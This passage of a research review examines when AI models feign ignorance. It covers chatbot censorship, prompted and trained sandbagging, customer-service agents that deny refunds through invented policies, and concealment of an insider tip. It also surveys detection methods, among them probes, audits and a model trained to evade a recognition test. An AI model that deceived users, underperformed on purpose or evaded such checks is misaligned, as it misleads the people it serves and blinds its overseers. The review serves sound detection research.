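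Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, is a clearer case. When Thomas Kent of Columbia University asked whether Russia is a democracy, Alice replied "I don't understand this topic", according to SAN's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. The research group Policy Genome later tested Alice and five other chatbots on seven Russian propaganda narratives about the war in Ukraine. Euronews (2026) reported that Alice refused to answer the questions in English. The researchers also filmed Alice's response to a question about the Bucha massacre, which Russian propaganda calls staged. Alice first produced an accurate answer, according to the Lithuanian website Res Publica, but a canned message then replaced it: "There are topics on which I may be mistaken. It's better to stay silent."

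The stated reason was false, since the accurate answer had already appeared on the screen. But if Noels and colleagues are right about canned messages, the model didn't write this one, so the film isn't evidence that the model tends to feign ignorance. The user can't tell whether the model wrote the message. Alice usually did answer in Russian, and Res Publica reports that six of seven replies endorsed the Kremlin's version.

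Many replies mix the two kinds of refusal. In an informal test for Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025), journalists asked GigaChat, another Russian chatbot, what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. It replied that its answers might be inaccurate, an appeal to ignorance, and that some topics were restricted, an open refusal. The journalists then asked about the photograph of a man standing in front of tanks, and it described the crackdown and the civilian deaths. When they asked how many people had died, it refused again.

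Another exchange in the same article resembles pretence but may have another explanation. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, at first replied that the Russian opposition politician Alexey Navalny was still alive as of the end of its training data. After a journalist supplied the date of Navalny's death, it named the village where he was imprisoned and gave the official account of his death. DeepSeek might have been hiding what it knew, but the date could also have helped it recall the facts, or it could have looked them up, since it had offered to search the internet.

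### Models told to do badly

When a model pretends not to know, an instruction is the easiest cause to establish because the researchers supply it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how researchers measured each model's normal score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, then asked it to aim for a particular score and compared the two results. The 2026 edition reports that models better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and that several closed commercial models did so markedly.

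This is unsurprising in a capable assistant, since the models were doing what the researchers had asked. The experiment shows that a low score can be deliberate, but not how often a model would deliberately score low without being asked.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave a model both a reason and an instruction to do badly. They tested Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on 135 ordinary data-analysis tasks. The prompt gave Kimi the goal of helping as many users as possible and stated that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would lead to retraining that ended this work. It also directed Kimi to underperform on such tests without revealing that it was doing so. A note before each question described the question as part of such a test.

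Because a wrong answer can be an honest mistake, the researchers used only questions that Kimi had answered correctly without the note, and they counted a wrong answer only if another model judged it deliberate after reading Kimi's reasoning. By this measure, Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it.

The 43% sandbagging rate depended mainly on whether Kimi believed the note. In about half of the cases, Kimi's reasoning expressed doubt that the test was real, and it then nearly always answered honestly. In the 42% of cases where it accepted the note, it almost always gave a deliberately wrong answer. Haroen and colleagues then trained Kimi on invented documents that described the test as real. The doubts almost disappeared and sandbagging rose to 96%, though Kimi still never sandbagged in the plain condition. Across six variations of the scenario, the training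 raised the rate from 47% to 86%.

Both filters have weaknesses. A model may fail a question it has answered correctly once, so the researchers also had to read its reasoning. But Haroen and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can become a less accurate account of how it reaches its answers as training continues. Their sources include OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a published report on the model's tests and risks.

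### Models trained to withhold answers

Political censorship is the best-documented case outside the laboratory of models being trained to withhold answers. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require companies to keep prohibited political content out of their models' answers. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

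A refusal rate doesn't show that a model knew the answer. Decades of censorship have removed much of this material from Chinese websites, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text might lack it. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, which could be a lie or a guess. Pan and Xu tested whether missing training data could explain the refusals by asking the same questions in English. The Chinese models refused less often, but the change was much smaller than the gap between them and the American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain it. ChatGLM refused least, possibly because it came out before the regulations took effect or because of its academic origins. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove the regulations caused the refusals.

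Pan and Xu's refusal rates also leave out some replies that claimed a lack of information. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that there was "no official information" in China identifying Wei as an activist. This may be true, since the government is unlikely to describe Wei that way, but a user could easily take it to mean that calling him an activist was unfounded. Pan and Xu counted the reply as an inaccurate answer. Their measure of refusal looked for common phrases in replies of up to 100 characters, so it would miss a longer, more elaborate denial.

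Censored models usually don't claim ignorance. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, keeping only those that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and openly refused the other 2.7%. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. More often, its reasoning contained sensitive material that its final answer left out.

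How often models disguise a refusal can also depend on the language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore make the models look more forthcoming in Chinese than they are. When asked to classify the items by their potential to lead to collective action, four Chinese models could classify items they refused to act on, so a failure to understand the request doesn't explain those refusals.

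*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such models hold the missing facts. The researchers wrote questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 true facts that answers could include. Over ten replies to each question, a small Qwen3 model gave 26% of these facts. After further training on examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they couldn't have taught the model the facts.

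The 47-percentage-point gap is large, but part of it may have causes other than concealment. Any short answer omits facts without hiding them, and training can make answers more complete as well as more candid. Training on ordinary conversations also made the replies more truthful, perhaps because it weakened the earlier censorship training. The researchers also chose their 90 test questions from the 100, out of 960, that another Qwen3 model answered least accurately. The figures therefore show that the model held many facts it wasn't giving, but not how often it withholds facts in general.

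Researchers also train models to sandbag to test ways of catching them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, training some to do badly on tests under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. A password restored the sandbagging models' full performance, proving that they still had the ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes models trained to review code but leave out the security flaws that were hardest to find. Someone who receives a short list of flaws from such a model has no reason to suspect that it found others. These experiments show that developers, or someone tampering with a model, could create this behaviour on purpose, but they provide no evidence that it arises by accident.

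### Concealment without an instruction

A model pretends not to know by its own choice if it has the answer and hides it for an advantage, without being instructed or specifically trained to hide it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes close to showing this. The researchers had 18 models act as customer-service agents in eight settings, including airline refunds, security deposits and vehicle recalls. In a typical case, the written policy entitles a customer to a refund to the original payment card, but the company would rather keep the money.

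Before each conversation, the same model had to say whether the customer was entitled to the refund or other remedy, with no customer present and no incentive to deny it. The researchers counted only cases where it answered correctly. In one version, they gave the agent a private business objective that favoured the company, without mentioning deception. In another, they told it to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation. Another model judged the conversations, and a false claim counted only if the judge quoted it. The table averages the rates over three levels of customer trust.

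| Conversations with a false claim | Incentive only | Told to deny the entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 models | 24–25% | about 69% |

How often a model deceives when told to poorly predicts how often it will deceive without being told. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims about equally often when instructed to, but when given only an incentive, DeepSeek made them about 15 times as often as MiniMax. A test that only instructs models to sandbag, like the one with target scores, could greatly overstate the risk from some models.

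This is stronger evidence than most because the researchers checked beforehand what the agent knew. If an agent correctly states that a customer is owed a refund and then denies the refund, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The check doesn't cover other false claims, such as an invented fee or deadline, which could be ordinary errors. For those, the researchers had to compare the results with conversations without a conflicting incentive.

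Very few of these lies were feigned ignorance, however. In every setting except debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies the researchers analysed involved an invented policy. Omitting relevant information, which is closer to withholding knowledge, was also common, at 88% for security deposits and 86% for vehicle recalls. These percentages combine conversations with and without an instruction to deceive. The lies also benefited the company, whose objective the researchers had put in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show models pursuing ends of their own.

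The simulated customer's trust in the agent had little effect on how often the agent lied, but a large effect on how often the customer caught the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, the customer caught 72% of lies when it started with low trust and 32% when it started with high trust. Real customers may behave differently, but a user who already trusts a model is probably also less likely to question its "I don't know".

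A model that hides information to mislead someone should hide it less when that person already knows it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. It then had to say whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov compared the scores the model gave to the true and false answers before it chose any words. In one version, the trader's manager already knew about the tip. In the other, the manager knew only what the trader reported. No money was at stake in either version.

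| Increase in preference for concealment when the manager didn't know | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positively worded questions | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negatively worded questions | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

The averages hide how much the wording mattered. Reversing the question removed most of the effect, which should not have happened if the models were mainly responding to the chance to mislead the manager. The result may also have a simpler explanation. The version with the informed manager stated that someone had told the trader about the merger before it was public. This repeats the correct answer, so it could make a model more likely to tell the truth even if it took no account of what the manager believed. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

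Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave the model only a reason to hide the tip, which was to keep the gains from the trade. Others also told it how, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the method raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A model that concealed the tip without being told how might still have been imitating stories of insider trading in its training text, and Shkolnikov leaves the origin of the motive open.

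A single false denial is even weaker evidence that a model is pretending, because software usually picks each word partly at random. In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov asked the models about factual records in the prompt. When the software's settings allowed the false answer, about one reply in five was false, sometimes even though the model gave the true answer a higher score. Such a reply would look like a lie in a transcript, but asking again would often produce the true answer.

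An open refusal doesn't prove that a model is hiding something, either. A model that replies "I won't tell you my number" may not have a number. When Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE", neither the text nor the model's state contained a choice yet. When the models were later asked about the secret, their answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt assigned them a secret choice instead, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

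Haroen and colleagues searched for models that would hide their aims without being told to, behaving well only because they believed someone was watching. They placed 13 open reasoning models in scenarios where misbehaving would let the model avoid a threat, such as being shut down or restricted. None of the models reliably hid its aims. They mostly either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test. This is why the researchers had to instruct Kimi to sandbag. The search relied on the models' written reasoning and didn't include the largest commercial models, so it can't rule out the behaviour elsewhere.

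### How common is it in ordinary use?

None of these experiments measured how often models feign ignorance with ordinary users. Some commercial models have done the opposite, claiming to have found or done things they hadn't. Casademunt and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which says an early version made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't check. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done.

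The closest available estimate of how often models feign ignorance in everyday use comes from Noels and colleagues, who prompted models with "Tell me about" followed by a name. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, while 8.8% described the wrong person or were otherwise too inaccurate to use. Since the refusals included open ones and honest statements of ignorance, feigned ignorance must have accounted for less than 3.3% of replies, even on a politically sensitive subject. That figure is an average across models from 2024, and the rates for the two Russian models were much higher. It also excludes replies that answered the question but omitted something important. Even if feigned ignorance is rare among all replies, it could still be common among the few in which a model declines to answer.

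## Can hidden knowledge be told from missing knowledge?

The forced-answer test relies on a model trying to answer correctly once it can no longer decline. A model hiding an answer may instead pick a wrong option, and the researcher would then count its "I don't know" as true. To catch this, researchers have looked for traces of the hidden answer in the model's choices, activations, and replies to direct questions.

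### Scores too low for ignorance

Clinicians who suspect someone of faking an impairment sometimes use a multiple-choice test, because a person who knows none of the answers will still get some right by luck. On 100 questions with four options each, blind guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3.

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that average, and a blind guesser would score that low only about once in 1,000 tests. Someone who scores 12 has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. The guess correction gives k = (0.12 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.17. Nobody can know a negative share of the answers, so this result suggests that the person wasn't trying to answer correctly.

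A score near 25 doesn't rule out faking. Someone who avoids every answer they know and guesses the rest would have to know about 52 of the 100 answers to score 12 on average. Someone who knew only 20 would score about 20, which could easily happen by luck. On a test of 1,000 questions, someone who knew the same share of the answers would average 200 right instead of the 250 expected from guessing, a gap of 3.7 standard deviations. A careful faker could still avoid detection by answering enough questions correctly to bring their score up to chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), which tried the method on language models, reports that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking.

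The experiment used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, but mostly by favouring certain positions, choosing option E 32% of the time and F 26%.

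The instruction to "underperform" may have been too vague. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of eight combinations of model and subject, and Qwen got 2.4% of the economics questions right. So both models could avoid right answers, but telling them to underperform hadn't made them do it. Llama stayed above chance even with the more precise instruction.

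Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the way the question-writers arranged the options. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. With the options rotated, it got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. But it chose the same letter in both orders on only 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the standard for a fixed choice of position.

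The content of the options still affected Llama's choices, since it chose E more often when E was right. Overall it scored 21.7%, compared with 38.0% when it was trying. After correcting for guessing, these scores imply that it knew 13% and 31% of the answers. A forced-answer test of this uncooperative Llama would therefore miss more than half of what it knew, and a score of 21.7% would not look suspicious.

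Favouring a position can also cause a false alarm. If most of the right answers in a test were at A, Llama would score well below chance without deliberately avoiding them, so a researcher has to spread the right answers evenly over the positions. Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its choices, because Llama's became much more concentrated when it underperformed. But only one model has shown this pattern, and a more capable one might choose its wrong answers by content instead of by position.

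### Looking for signs in unrelated writing

An auditor may not know which subject a model is hiding. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether concealment detectably changes everything a model writes. They made models feign ignorance of a subject, such as athletes or philosophy, and had them write short stories unrelated to it. They then checked whether a small classifier could distinguish these stories from those written by the unaltered models.

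The classifier was right more than 95% of the time when the researchers had trained the models to conceal the subject, because the training made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. When a prompt told the models to conceal the subject, accuracy was at most 73% for models of around 8 billion parameters, even though the classifier had been trained on stories by the same model it was tested on. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, accuracy was no better than chance.

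This is a hard version of the problem, because a model isn't concealing anything while it writes a story about something else. Despite this failure, concealment may still be detectable when the auditor asks about the right subject.

### A recognition test

Police investigators have a method for that easier case, called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect a detail of the crime among plausible decoys and measures whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to the true one. An innocent person has no reason to react to one item more than another. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted the idea by giving a model a question and its possible answers and recording the model's activations at the last token of each answer.

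The researcher first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the researcher subtracts the average activations at the decoys from the activations at the right option. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction, *w*:

w = average of (activations at the right option − average activations at the decoys).

On a new question, each option *j* gets a score equal to the dot product of its activations with that direction:

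score(j) = activations at option j · w.

The option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise. To flag possible concealment, Dingeto measures the gap between recognition and reply:

gap = highest score − score of the option the model chose.

Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the scores are 2.1 for Oasis, 0.4 for the Stone Roses, 0.3 for the Happy Mondays and −0.2 for the Smiths. If the model answers "the Stone Roses", the gap between the top score and the score of its answer is 1.7, which suggests that it recognised Oasis and chose something else. If the scores are instead 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the same answer leaves a gap of only 0.1, as we would expect if the model were guessing.

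Dingeto told eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The highest-scoring option was the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, the highest-scoring option was correct 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and ten questions were enough to find a direction that worked on Gemma 2 9B.

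These figures show that the test can usually identify an answer the model is known to be hiding. An auditor has the harder task of deciding whether a model that answered wrongly was hiding the right answer or never had it. Some option will score highest even when the model can't answer the question, so some gaps will appear by chance. Dingeto measured how well the size of the gap separated the two cases in three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The first had learned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the second unless it contained a password. The third had undergone circuit-breaking, a kind of training meant to interrupt unwanted answers.

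| AUROC for concealed against unknown answers | Gap in activations | Output probabilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The password-locked and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so their output probabilities partly exposed them. In a separate comparison of concealed and honest answers, output probabilities became much less useful for telling the two apart as the concealed answers became more confident, with AUROC falling from 0.99 to 0.68. The AUROC for the gap in activations stayed near 0.95.

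Wording, which probes can pick up on, explains little of this result. A classifier that saw only the text of the options had an accuracy of 0.30 in finding the answers the trigger-trained model concealed, compared with 0.82 for a probe of the model's activations. The flag, however, relies on a direction that Dingeto calibrated on the same model before it was trained to conceal answers. A developer may have that earlier version, but someone using a commercial chatbot doesn't.

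Dingeto also used steering to test whether the model uses the direction to choose an answer. Adding the direction to Gemma's activations at a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. As a control, adding a direction that favours writing that option's letter had no effect. The recognition direction therefore seems to affect which answer the model prefers, not just which letter it writes. However, the steering failed more than four times in five, and removing the direction did not show that the model needs it.

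### When the knowledge has been removed

A test for hidden knowledge should also find nothing when the model lacks the knowledge. One way to check this is with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model, such as information useful for making biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. If it works, the model's "I don't know" about that subject is true.

Dingeto applied the unlearning method RMU to Gemma 2 9B. Recognition of the right answers fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. In a Qwen model that others had trained to unlearn, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.36 on biology. By contrast, recognition was 0.93 in the password-locked model and 0.90 in the circuit-broken one. When Dingeto removed only Gemma's knowledge of cybersecurity, recognition in biology and chemistry also dropped, but stayed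 well above chance.

The drop after unlearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it seems. RMU misdirects the model's activations for the forgotten subject, and the recognition test reads those activations. A low score could therefore mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the training scrambled the signal while some of the knowledge remains. Dingeto cites studies in which a little further training brought back much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. For this test, Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. That is a reasonable standard for judging an abstention, since a user can't retrain the model to get an answer. It is less reassuring to a developer who plans to release the model's weights, because other people could then retrain the model.

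The wording of an unlearned model's reply adds little evidence about whether its knowledge is hidden or missing. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists the stock replies that researchers train models to give about forgotten subjects, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." The second would be false of anything the model had learned and then unlearned. A developer can also use much the same training to hide knowledge. Ashok and colleagues describe how researchers adapt unlearning so that the model still answers when the question comes with a password. Without the password, a model that hides its knowledge might give the same reply as one that has lost it.

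### From wrong answers to "I don't know"

Dingeto's experiments used models that gave wrong answers, so they don't show how well the recognition test works when a model abstains. If a model replies "I don't know", the gap can't be calculated, because the model hasn't chosen an option to compare with the highest-scoring one. A researcher could instead use the highest score alone, expecting it to be high when the model recognises an answer and low when it doesn't.

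Dingeto used that simpler measure for open questions. The candidate answers were sampled from the model itself, some under conditions that encouraged it to answer properly. The highest score separated concealed from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.776 in one trained model. This version is the most likely to carry over to abstentions, but the researcher would still need a list of candidates that included the right answer. If the model declined every time, the researcher would have to get those candidates from another source.

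Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did test denials of knowledge, using a different kind of probe. In their data, a user states a harmful purpose, presents a question about biological, chemical or computer security, and asks only whether the model knows the answer. A reply such as "I don't know the answer to the question" counts as a lie if the model had a settled answer when asked the same question neutrally. The researchers trained their probes on a simpler kind of lie, in which the model was prompted to deceive the user about whether a plain statement was true.

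The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on. When separating false denials of knowledge from true ones, they reached 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and 0.69 for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. Qwen's score was 0.87 when the test also included replies in which the model admitted knowing the answer, but much of that score came from distinguishing "yes" from "no", which a person can do by reading the reply.

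These probes' failure shows that a lie detector with nearly perfect scores on one kind of lie may be close to useless on feigned ignorance. Dingeto's test might still work, because it looks for recognition of a particular answer rather than signs of lying. Training the probes on more examples tended to make them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they fitted the original kind too closely.

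A model can also be trained to evade the recognition test. Dingeto trained one to keep its knowledge, hide it unless a trigger was present, and suppress the signal that the test measures. Recognition without the trigger fell to 0.34, about the same as for unknown questions, and several other probes also failed. But the model got only 11% of those questions right, below the 25% expected by chance, so the below-chance test would have detected the hiding. A model trained to score 25% could evade that test too. Dingeto therefore limits the method to models that have not been trained to evade it.

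### Asking the model directly

Asking the model whether it told the truth takes much less work. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the usefulness of a yes-or-no answer depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about secret goals and similar topics. A version trained to have a hidden objective admitted to having "a hidden objective" but denied having "a secret objective". On another set of questions, Llama falsely confessed to particular hidden behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

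Cooney and colleagues also trained Qwen models to hide things, and two of the designs come close to feigned ignorance. These models treat the user as a woman, or as a man, but deny having any information about the user's gender. To check that the models' belief about gender was real, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it. One model, asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, used the feminine form of the verb. Models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief in 78% of these tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

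An auditor could expose feigned ignorance without seeing inside the model by giving it another task where the fact would be useful. If the model relies on the fact there, its claim not to know it was false. But the auditor first has to guess which fact the model is hiding, and a model that doesn't use the fact may not have needed it for that task.

The researchers compared four lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on the models they had trained. One detector was a probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly judged honest. Chance is 0.5.

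| Median balanced accuracy | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe reading the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. The other scores partly reflect badly placed thresholds. The probes' thresholds were set on ordinary conversations and didn't suit the trained models. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so they ranked lies above honest replies more reliably than their accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65 suggest.

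Later work got much better results from some of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 150,000 conversations and tested them on seven of these designs and one of their own. Their main probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. A much simpler method, similar to P(True), did about as well, at 0.913. For this, they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which it would actually write.

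The probe did less well on the two models that hide the user's gender, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. It scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks. The probe's score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model underperforming. The researchers also used the models' written reasoning to help decide which denials to include, so the test excluded lies that left no trace there.

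Direct questioning has also worked well on censored models. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Chinese models whether their own answers on censored subjects were false, the models judged nearly as well as an uncensored model. However, the test covered only false statements about politics. To judge an "I don't know", a model would have to report on its own knowledge instead of checking a claim about the world.

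If feigned ignorance is rare, even a good detector's flags will often be wrong. The best result in Hollinsworth and colleagues' set was for a model that secretly promoted a cloud-computing company. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials. Suppose a detector worked that well on abstentions, and 1 in 100 abstentions was feigned. Out of 10,000 abstentions, it would flag 94 of the 100 feigned ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

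The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit came closer to the conditions a real investigator would face, because the auditors didn't know which of the five models were underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after the rules allowed them to train the models. They could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate how often such audits would fail. The people who made the models were also trying to fool the auditors, so a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

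## Can training make the statement match the knowledge?

Developers can train a model to decline only the questions it can't answer, instead of trying to catch false abstentions afterwards. The training examples are hard to make because whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on what that particular model knows, whereas "Berlin" is the right answer to a question about Germany's capital for every model.

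### Labels from a single test

Zhang, Diao and colleagues set out the basic method in *R-Tuning* (2023). They asked a model each question in a training set once and noted which ones it got right. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers to all the questions, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to the questions it had missed with an expression of uncertainty. Later researchers mostly use this variant, with "I don't know" as the replacement.

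The trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered, but a model can also achieve that by declining too many questions. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that this kind of training cut the share of all questions answered correctly by over a third, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries.

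Testing each question only once is part of the problem, because it misjudges borderline questions. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 70% of the time. If the researcher samples one answer to each, about 30 will get the label "I don't know", and the model will learn to decline questions it usually gets right. Using the model's most likely answer removes the randomness, but a tiny difference in probability between two answers can still decide the label.

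Very similar questions can also get opposite labels. A model may have learned where one minor actor was born but not another, while its activations for the two questions are almost the same. Training it to answer one and decline the other may teach it to decline both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs when they compared the activations for questions with opposite labels.

Labels based on the original model can also be wrong by the end of training, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the right option rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. That figure counts even tiny rises, so it doesn't show how many answers became right.

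To fix this, they dropped the "I don't know" examples that improved in this trial run and kept only those on which the model had been least certain. This reduced unnecessary abstentions, but it also left out questions that the model confidently gets wrong, which are the stable errors that Sadeghi and Becker found hard to turn into abstentions.

### Labels from internal states

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, took the labels from the model's activations instead. They had a model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a linear probe to predict from its activations whether each answer was right. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. For a new question with activations *x*, the distance from the boundary is

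d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and offset. The researchers kept the 25% of further questions that lay farthest from the boundary. They trained the model to answer those on the "known" side and decline those on the other. Close to the boundary, the probe was little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA as reliability scores out of 100. A score is high only if the trained model both answers the questions the original model got right and declines those it got wrong.

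| How the researchers chose the training examples | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| One answer per question, no filter | 75.0 |
| Ten answers per question, keeping those all right or all wrong | 76.2 |
| Probe, farthest 25% | 77.6 |
| Probe, middle 25% | 74.6 |
| Probe, nearest 25% | 73.2 |

For Llama 3 8B, the probe raised the score from 74.4 to 77.1. These gains are real but small, and most of the improvement may come from removing doubtful examples rather than from reading the model's activations. For Qwen, using repeated answers instead of the probe achieved nearly half of the gain. When the researchers took the activations from the end of the model's answer instead of the question, Qwen scored 75.6, lower than with repeated answers. The test also defines a known question by a single answer from the original model, so it misclassifies borderline questions just as the original recipe does.

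The reliability score can be high even when many abstentions are false. An and colleagues also tested their method on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The original model got 28.8% of these wrong. The trained version with the best score declined 35.0%, and its F1 score for abstention, which combines how many of its abstentions were on missed questions with how many missed questions it declined, was 0.611. The share of all questions that it declined and the original had missed must therefore be

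0.611 × (28.8 + 35.0)/2 = 19.5%.

The other 15.5%, or 44% of its abstentions, were on questions the original model had answered correctly. The same calculation for the other trained versions gives between 41% and 55%.

Raising the share of training questions that the model should answer increased both its right answers and its wrong ones. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can't remove false abstentions and false answers at the same time.

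### Paying the model to decline

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which answers the model knows. The model tries each question many times, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Standard training on mathematics gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing for the reason Kalai and colleagues give. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation.

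If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is p − λ(1 − p) for answering and 0 for declining. As with penalties stated in a prompt, answering is better than declining only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 95% when it is 20. If *p* is not above the threshold for any question, the model's best policy is to decline them all.

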